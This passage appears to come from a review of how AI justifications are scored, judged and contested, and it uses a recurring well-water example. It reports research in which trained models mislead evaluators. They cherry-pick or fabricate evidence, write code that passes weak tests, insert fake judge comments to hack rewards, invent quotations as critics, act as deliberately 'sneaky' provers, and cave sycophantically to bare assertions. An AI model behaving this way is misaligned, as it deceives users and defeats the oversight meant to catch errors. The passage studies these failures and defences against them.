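The judges score each answer on Govier's three criteria, giving 1 if a criterion is fully met, 0.5 if it is partly met and 0 if it is not met. They then score the whole defence on three similar dimensions: whether it describes the dilemma and the earlier arguments accurately, whether its parts bear on the points they are meant to support or counter, and whether it deals adequately with the questions taken together (global sufficiency). A defence fails if it gets a 0 on any of these scores. The judges also rate how far the model keeps to its position under questioning (commitment stability), but a low rating there does not count as a failure.

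The method doesn't favour a particular moral theory. A model can do well whether it argues from consequences or from duties, as long as it answers the questions its argument raises.

### One exchange, scored

Suppose the system's justification is that the laboratory report gives 6 mg/L, so the well is within the limit. The questions, answers and scores below are invented.

| Question | System's answer | Acceptability | Relevance | Grounds |
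|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the laboratory measure nitrate accurately? | It has accreditation for nitrate, and here is the register entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What exactly did the laboratory assert? | The bottle from this well contained 6 mg/L | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Has anything changed the water since sampling? | No, the log gives a date after the flood | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second answer gets 0.5 for grounds because a statement about a bottle only partly supports a conclusion about the well today. The third gets 0 because the date may be when the bottle reached the laboratory. Counting the defence as a failure is more informative than reporting its average of about 0.83, because it leaves the farmer's question unanswered.

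The result also depends on how closely the judge reads. A judge might give the third answer full marks without considering what the date records. That would raise the average to about 0.94 and turn a failure into a pass.

The judge might not ask the third question, because it isn't one of the six for the argument from expert opinion, and the protocol uses only the most prominent scheme in each text. The system should still answer it by Govier's standard, because the farmer takes the flood seriously. A version of the protocol for real users should therefore include their objections.

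Suppose the system answers the third question differently: "The log gives a date after the flood, but that may be the date the bottle arrived. If so, I can't tell whether the well is within the limit." This answer is better, but it still earns 0 as support for the original conclusion, and the commitment rating falls because the system has weakened its claim. It would earn 1 as support for the amended conclusion, that nobody knows yet. A rubric has to specify which conclusion the judge should score the answer against.

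### How nine models did

Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 dilemmas from MoralChoice, a collection of moral scenarios, choosing only those with no clearly preferable action. The models produced 3,389 usable defences, and the two judges scored each one, giving 6,778 scored cases. The judges agreed on whether a defence failed 89.6% of the time, and a human reviewer settled the 352 disagreements. Of the scored cases, 18.2% were failures.

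| Model | Average score | Failures | Commitment stability | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.90 | Not measured |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |
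| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same average score, but Claude failed more than twelve times as often, almost always because it hadn't given enough reason. It failed on global sufficiency in 51.1% of cases and on the grounds for individual answers in 22.5%. Llama 3.3 had the same weakness, failing in 29.8% and 46.9% of cases respectively, though partly because it ignored the required answer format and so mixed up its reasoning and its justification. No model failed on relevance in more than 0.5% of cases.

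The judges' 89.6% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most models rarely failed, which left little to disagree about. The judges disagreed on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, and these two models produced about two thirds of the failures. They disagreed on less than 5% of the defences from any other model.

Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models can defend their reasoning when someone challenges the individual steps. The scores support this for these dilemmas. But a system that chose its verdict to please the farmer could answer the questions just as well, so a good defence is not evidence that the stated reasons produced the verdict. Henselmans and colleagues also cite work in which the same models' moral verdicts failed tests of coherence, so a model may be able to defend a verdict that it would not give consistently.

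### Evasion or honest qualification

Defences that scored low for grounds were about as long as those that scored high (medians of 738 and 767 words), but they contained more hedging. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared 13.4 times per 1,000 words in them and 8.8 times in the rest. Expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 34.4% of defences with low global sufficiency and 17.5% of the others.

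The models may have been evading the questions, or they may have been honestly limiting their claims and the judges marked them down for it. Henselmans and colleagues favour the first interpretation. The qualifications came after the critical questions, usually without any retraction, which they compare to an arguer who avoids commitment whenever a difficulty comes up. But they acknowledge that the rubric records only that a claim was narrowed, not whether there was good reason to narrow it. They also searched the defences for explicit concessions such as "you're right" and found none in 96.7% of them.

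Their other reply is that a concession counts against a model only because nobody in the test can accept it. When a model has to justify a decision to someone it affects, conceding a point can be a legitimate step towards agreement. They therefore call for tests in which the model has a role and an affected person can accept or reject its concessions. Such tests would be more realistic, but acceptance is a weak standard by itself, because a farmer who is tired of bottled water might accept a bad answer.

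Earlier evidence gives some reason to suspect that the judges were influenced by how confident an answer sounded. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had already marked as right or wrong and added phrases of confidence or doubt without changing the content. The judge models also saw a reference answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers as originally written, but only 47.8% after phrases of doubt were added. People judged the answers by their correctness and were not biased against such phrases. The effect was much smaller for Llama 3 70B, whose acceptance rate fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. The newer judges that Henselmans and colleagues used may therefore be less prone to it, though their scores alone are not enough to tell.

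A tester could separate evasion from honesty by controlling whether a concession is warranted. The tester could prepare two versions of the log, one with the heading "date sampled" and the other with "date received", and ask the same question about each. A good system would stand by its claim in the first case and withdraw it in the second. An evasive system would hedge in both cases, and a stubborn one would stand by its claim in both. The same method could work for moral dilemmas, by adding a fact that plainly defeats one of the model's premises. The tester would then know that the model should concede the premise, even though the verdict would still have no answer key.

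### Reasoning compared with justification

Henselmans and colleagues found that, for all eight models with readable reasoning, the reasoning was easier to defend than the justification that followed it, even though the model writes the justification for a reader. The reasoning scored significantly higher on every dimension except the relevance of individual answers, where both texts were near the maximum.

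The differences were small. The largest, 0.037 out of 1, was in how accurately the defence as a whole described the case. That is equivalent to about one defence in 14 moving up a grade.

The comparison was also uneven. Models could see both the reasoning and the justification when defending the reasoning, but only the justification when defending the justification. For most models, the reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification, which gave the judges more text in which to find adequate grounds.

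Henselmans and colleagues reply that the advantage did not increase with the difference in length. GLM 5.1 had the greatest difference in length but the smallest advantage on the global scores. For Claude, the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning, which scored higher than the justification despite being shorter. They suggest that models write justifications in a style that leaves out trade-offs and ways the conclusion could be wrong, both of which good grounds need to include. This is a fair answer to the point about length but, as they acknowledge, not to the point about extra information. That information could easily account for a difference of a few hundredths. They propose a test that gives the model comparable material when it defends its justification.

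The reasoning and the justification also often used different argument schemes, in 20.5% to 42% of dilemmas depending on the model. The most common scheme was value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it serves a goal that some value supports. Its share fell from about 72% of the reasoning texts to 67% of the justifications, while the share of arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. Henselmans and colleagues call this "rhetorical recoding". They think models move towards arguments from consequences because these are easier to defend in a short text.

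Such a shift could mislead someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose the system concludes that the farmer should tell the tenant about the doubtful test because the tenant has a right to know, but the justification it gives is that the tenant might drink unsafe water. The farmer replies that the tenant drinks only bottled water. This rebuts the stated justification but not the reasoning that led to the conclusion, so the system may keep its conclusion and the farmer won't see why.

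Some of the measured differences are probably classification errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge, and it had to pick one scheme for each text even when the text contained several. Labelling each text twice would show how often the judge gives the same text different labels. But random errors are unlikely to explain the overall move towards consequences, because they should affect both kinds of text about equally.

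### Bias in the judges

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions, scored the answers and also competed. It had the highest failure rate of all, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. Henselmans and colleagues add that GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on global sufficiency about as often as Claude itself did. GPT-5.4 was also both a judge and a contestant, and it came first. Claude disagreed with GPT-5.4 about failure in only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's defences, so self-preference doesn't explain GPT-5.4's low failure rate, though it could still have raised its average score.

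Self-preference is hard to measure, because a model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies did not separate the two. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They look only at outputs that fail a criterion and calculate:

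self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own failures / average rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge on these problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio comes from a small number of mistakes.

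On medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.93, not clearly different from 1. The reference was a majority vote of five models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could hide some of its bias. In a separate instruction-following test, Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Using two judges that are also being evaluated offers less protection.

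*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists earlier findings that judges also favour answers because of their position, length or sentiment. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied how judges explain their verdicts when something irrelevant has swayed them. They use the term rationalisation bias for cases where a judge gives plausible reasons that did not determine its verdict. For example, a judge might choose one of two equivalent summaries because it is longer, but praise its detail.

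Researchers had five small open models judge pairs of summaries, most with the same content in different words, and compared three procedures. In the plain procedure, the judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In the criteria procedure, it was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the evidence-first procedure, it wrote notes with quotations on each criterion, then scored the summaries using only those notes.

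| Result | Plain | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent summaries judged equal | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts shifted towards a padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Verdicts shifted towards a more confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Verdicts changed after false labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

Asking judges to consider criteria helped them recognise equivalent texts but made them more easily swayed by length and a confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns extra credit on criteria such as fluency. Scoring justifications with a rubric could introduce the same biases. Govier's criteria don't include fluency, but a confident answer might still seem to have better grounds.

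Having the judge write down its evidence before scoring seems a sensible precaution. In the well case, the judge would have to quote the log's column heading before it scored the answer about the date. Support for the method is limited, because the study used only summaries and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and reported no confidence intervals. A judge that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by length or tone, so the method needs testing on pairs in which one text is better than the other.

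### What human ratings can anchor

People often disagree about arguments, which makes it harder to check a model judge by comparing it with them. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate 304 short arguments from 1 to 3 on 15 dimensions, including overall quality. Depending on the dimension, all three gave the same score for only 17% to 45% of the arguments. At least two agreed on 88% to 98%, but three people choosing scores at random would do so 78% of the time.

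The experts' ratings for logical and rhetorical quality were also closely correlated (0.81). Good reasoning may have been more persuasive in these texts, or the experts may have found the two qualities hard to tell apart. Either way, a model could match such ratings by recognising persuasive writing.

The ratings are least useful for global sufficiency (whether an argument rebuts foreseeable objections), the dimension on which Claude failed most often. A majority of the experts gave the top score to only one of the 304 arguments and the lowest to 231, so a judge model can't learn much from the ratings about what a thorough reply to objections looks like.

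*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compared the choices of 12 open models between pairs of arguments with the choices people made. The best model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we can't know how closely a second person would have agreed with the first. When asked again, the models gave different labels in at most 7.75% of cases, but this consistency doesn't show that the labels were correct.

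People sometimes disagree about an argument without anyone having made a mistake. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) argues that raters with different experiences and values will disagree about which arguments are good, and to some extent even about their logic. The tenant and the farmer might reasonably disagree about whether avoiding needless alarm is a sufficient reason to wait, and averaging their ratings would not settle the question.

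Human judgment is a better reference for plain faults than for precise scores. Hoffmann and Catrambone argue that even if no criteria can identify good arguments, some features make an argument objectively bad. Henselmans and colleagues similarly propose their protocol as a minimal filter for defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. Only 144 of the 6,778 scored cases were contradictions, but all of them also failed on global sufficiency. Human reviewers could check such cases against the text, just as they could confirm that a log's heading reads "date received", but they could not show in the same way that a defence deserves 0.79 rather than 0.83.

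## How people use justifications, and what training for convincing ones does

A farmer reading a justification has to notice without prompting that the argument goes wrong at the log's "date received" heading, though most people could confirm what the heading says if told to look at it. In experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, the AI's reasons often don't help them notice such errors, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

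### Whether reasons help readers catch mistakes

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows the percentage of people's final answers that were right.

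| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| Both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |

An explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. When Theta gave no sources, people rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question, which is a problem for any system that depends on its users to question it. When Theta was wrong, 65% said they would probably ask one if it gave only its answer, compared with 28% if it also gave an explanation.

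Sources helped people reject wrong answers, though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time and those who didn't were right 24% of the time, but the people who looked may have been more careful anyway. The sources were real and mostly relevant. Visible contradictions also helped. People were right 30% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself and 17% when it didn't, but only three explanations contradicted themselves, so this result is less certain.

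Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that reasons improve decisions when they make an answer cheaper to check than to work out. Suppose an AI system says that there is a way through a maze. Without a reason, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person only has to follow it. Even a poor adviser is then useful. Someone who is right 80% of the time could get advice that is right only 10% of the time, accept it whenever it passes the check, and otherwise work alone. Their accuracy would be:

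0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Fok and Weld checked 29 earlier results for cases where a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. This happened in all five cases where the AI's reasons let people check the answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the answer and a confidence score were enough without any reasons. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which reasons allowed checking, and the results were already published, so this evidence supports their proposal but is not an independent test of it.

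A drawn path shows that there is a way out, but not whether there is a shorter way to another exit. The well argument has the same gap, because a reader who opens the laboratory's report can't tell from it whether the system left out another report. The system could narrow the gap by listing where it searched and what evidence it found against its conclusion.

### Showing readers a graph

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to draw a language model's reasons as an argument graph. Each of the 204 participants answered 15 questions, read the model's reasons after each one and could then change their answer. For five of the questions, the reasons argued for a wrong answer. Some participants read the reasons as text with headings, and others saw the same content as a graph with separate lines for support and objection. About half the participants were given verbal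 logic puzzles, and the rest were given visual ones that involved completing a pattern of shapes.

On the verbal puzzles, people given graphs followed the wrong reasons 14 percentage points less often than people given text, and changed to the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit appeared only on hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On the visual puzzles, graphs made people 23 points less likely to correct a wrong answer and 19 points more likely to reject a right one.

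People were less satisfied with graphs on the verbal puzzles, where graphs worked better, and more satisfied with them on the visual puzzles, where graphs worked worse. A designer who asked users what they liked would have chosen the wrong format both times. The benefit on verbal puzzles also seems to have gone mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

The well argument is closer to the verbal puzzles, but a logic puzzle contains everything a reader needs to find the mistake, while the farmer would have to look outside the graph, at the log. Other tools give people more help finding mistakes. The one in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) combines diagrams of a reasoning trace with automatic error detection, and its users found wrong steps more effectively than people reading plain text. In *Vis-CoT* (2025), users could remove a faulty step and insert their own, which let them fix arithmetic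 slips quickly.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes people longer than doing the work themselves. The farmer could easily find it less trouble to send off a new sample than to study a graph.

### Reasons made to persuade

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. According to this argumentative theory of reasoning, people are biased and rather lazy when they produce reasons, because they look for whatever supports their own side. They are more demanding when they evaluate reasons from someone who disagrees with them. A group can therefore reach the truth even if every member argues only for their own view, since bad arguments fail to convince the others.

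This works only if the audience can tell a good argument from a bad one. Fok and Weld describe research on when a group member with the right answer can win over the rest. The members need enough information, a shared system such as arithmetic, and enough knowledge to recognise a solution. The member with the answer also needs the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. Comparing 6 with 10 easily meets these conditions, but deciding how much a log should count against a memory does not. Kim and colleagues' participants were in a similar position with their difficult questions, and their ratings didn't separate the right explanations from the wrong ones.

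A system that writes reasons to persuade can still help its readers reach true conclusions if they can evaluate those reasons. Training can undermine this by adapting the system to its readers' particular weaknesses.

### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people rate a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training then changes the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If people sometimes rate convincing mistakes highly, training rewards those mistakes too.

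*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with real evaluators. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and one on their general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming reward imitated evaluators who run only a couple of simple tests. In the table, approval is in percentage points, and the other columns give percentages before and after training.

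| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

Training mostly made the models more convincing, and their answers were hardly more often correct than before. On the questions, they learned to cherry-pick or make up evidence and to write consistent but untrue arguments. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. A detector that almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

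These models had about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were in a hurry. But a farmer may not spend three minutes on an answer about a well either. Later work found the same pattern with a stronger model and an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its solutions.

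Kenton and colleagues also told the model to write its solutions as numbered steps. Accuracy then peaked lower and fell quickly. A structured format alone is therefore no protection, since a model can learn to fill each part with whatever the judge accepts.

### Training for reasons that a weaker checker can follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train the checker along with the model it checks. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, a larger model as the prover and a smaller one as the verifier. Each round has two stages:

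1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using a mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The next round trains the verifier on the new deceptions. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, and let q be 1 if the solution's correctness fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward r has to satisfy two conditions:

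r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Under the first condition, the helpful prover can never gain by giving a convincing wrong answer instead of a correct one. The second condition rewards it for making a correct answer easier to accept.

Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no people took part in the training. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which its developers have to keep out of use.

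The helpful prover was less accurate than a prover trained only to be correct, whose solutions people found hard to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The helpful prover was still more accurate than the model before training. The method also needs known answers. For wells, a developer could get some from old cases in which a later, independent sample settled the question, but those cases wouldn't settle whether to warn the tenant.

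### Debate as a source of missing objections

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and coauthors proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Debate is attractive for a system that justifies its own conclusions because an opponent can win by pointing out what the system left out, such as the heading on the log.

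*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the mixed results on debate from 2024. Akbir Khan and coauthors found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage under discussion. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage, so the debaters had probably helped partly by quoting it. Zachary Kenton and coauthors found smaller gains with judges who mostly had the same information as the debaters.

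Elasky and colleagues then had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic to the proposer raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The critic was no better than the judge in the pairings where debate failed, and the judge checked the solution much less often when there was a critic.

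Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first statement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that one good objection can be enough. In the well example, an objection about the date might be enough, provided the farmer checks the log instead of taking the critic's word for it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. About half started with a false belief about their subject. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

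Guessing would have given 50%, so 57.6% is not impressive by itself. But another group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, so debate probably helps people somewhat. This group then discussed the question together. Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests that discussion should help, but accuracy stayed at about 62%, perhaps because participants had already read both sides.

Results for model judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. On contested claims about topics like COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that model judges imitating particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

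Debate can also be part of training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one model played both solver and critic. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy from adding a critic was small, but accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it declined without the critic.

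The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so by the end of training, because it was rewarded for getting them rejected. A critic trained this way could give the farmer many invented doubts about a good report.

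All these researchers could measure such failures because they had the right answers. A developer without them sees only the judge's approval, which kept rising in Kenton and colleagues' experiment after accuracy started to fall. If a debate about warning the tenant changes a judge's mind, nobody can look up whether it corrected a mistake or caused one. The apparent quality of the arguments may not show which happened either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when defending what they believed, but sometimes wrote higher-quality arguments for the side they didn't believe. A tester could still put a false statement into one side's case and see whether the other side exposes it.

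### Yielding to good objections and not to insistent ones

When the farmer objects, the system becomes the audience. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how eight models respond when a user disagrees. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently and presented the second model's answer to the first as a user's objection. The first model had been right in about half the cases. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which it switched answers.

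| Form of the objection | Switched when right | Switched when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7 | 92.9 | 17.1 |
| The other model's full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 | 21.1 |
| Both answers side by side, with no user | 31.1 | 55.7 | 24.6 |

Overall, models conceded to the bare assertion 84.5% of the time and to full reasoning 56.1% of the time. Argument quality had some effect, since the full arguments that changed their answers were better on average than those that didn't. But a model was only about 1.2 times as likely to concede to the bare assertion when it had been wrong as when it had been right, so such a concession would give a farmer almost no new evidence about the water.

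The comparison doesn't fully separate insistence from argument, because a model might reasonably read "The answer should be C" as a correction from someone who has the answer key, and the request to assess full reasoning also covered the model's earlier analysis. The models are also old. Even so, a system that gives way like this would be contestable only in the sense that anyone could get it to accept any conclusion.

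Making the system more resistant to objections would reduce justified concessions as well as unjustified ones. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest changing the procedure instead. The system could write down the objection and, in a new session, compare it with the original argument, with no indication of which side the user is on. It would change its conclusion only if the objection defeats a premise or a step, or adds evidence against the conclusion.

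But hiding the speaker completely would go too far. "The ground was still dry when they came" is evidence because the farmer was there. The system should record it as the farmer's memory and count it once, however often the farmer repeats it. If the farmer says the answer should be no but gives no reason, the system should keep its conclusion for now and ask why.
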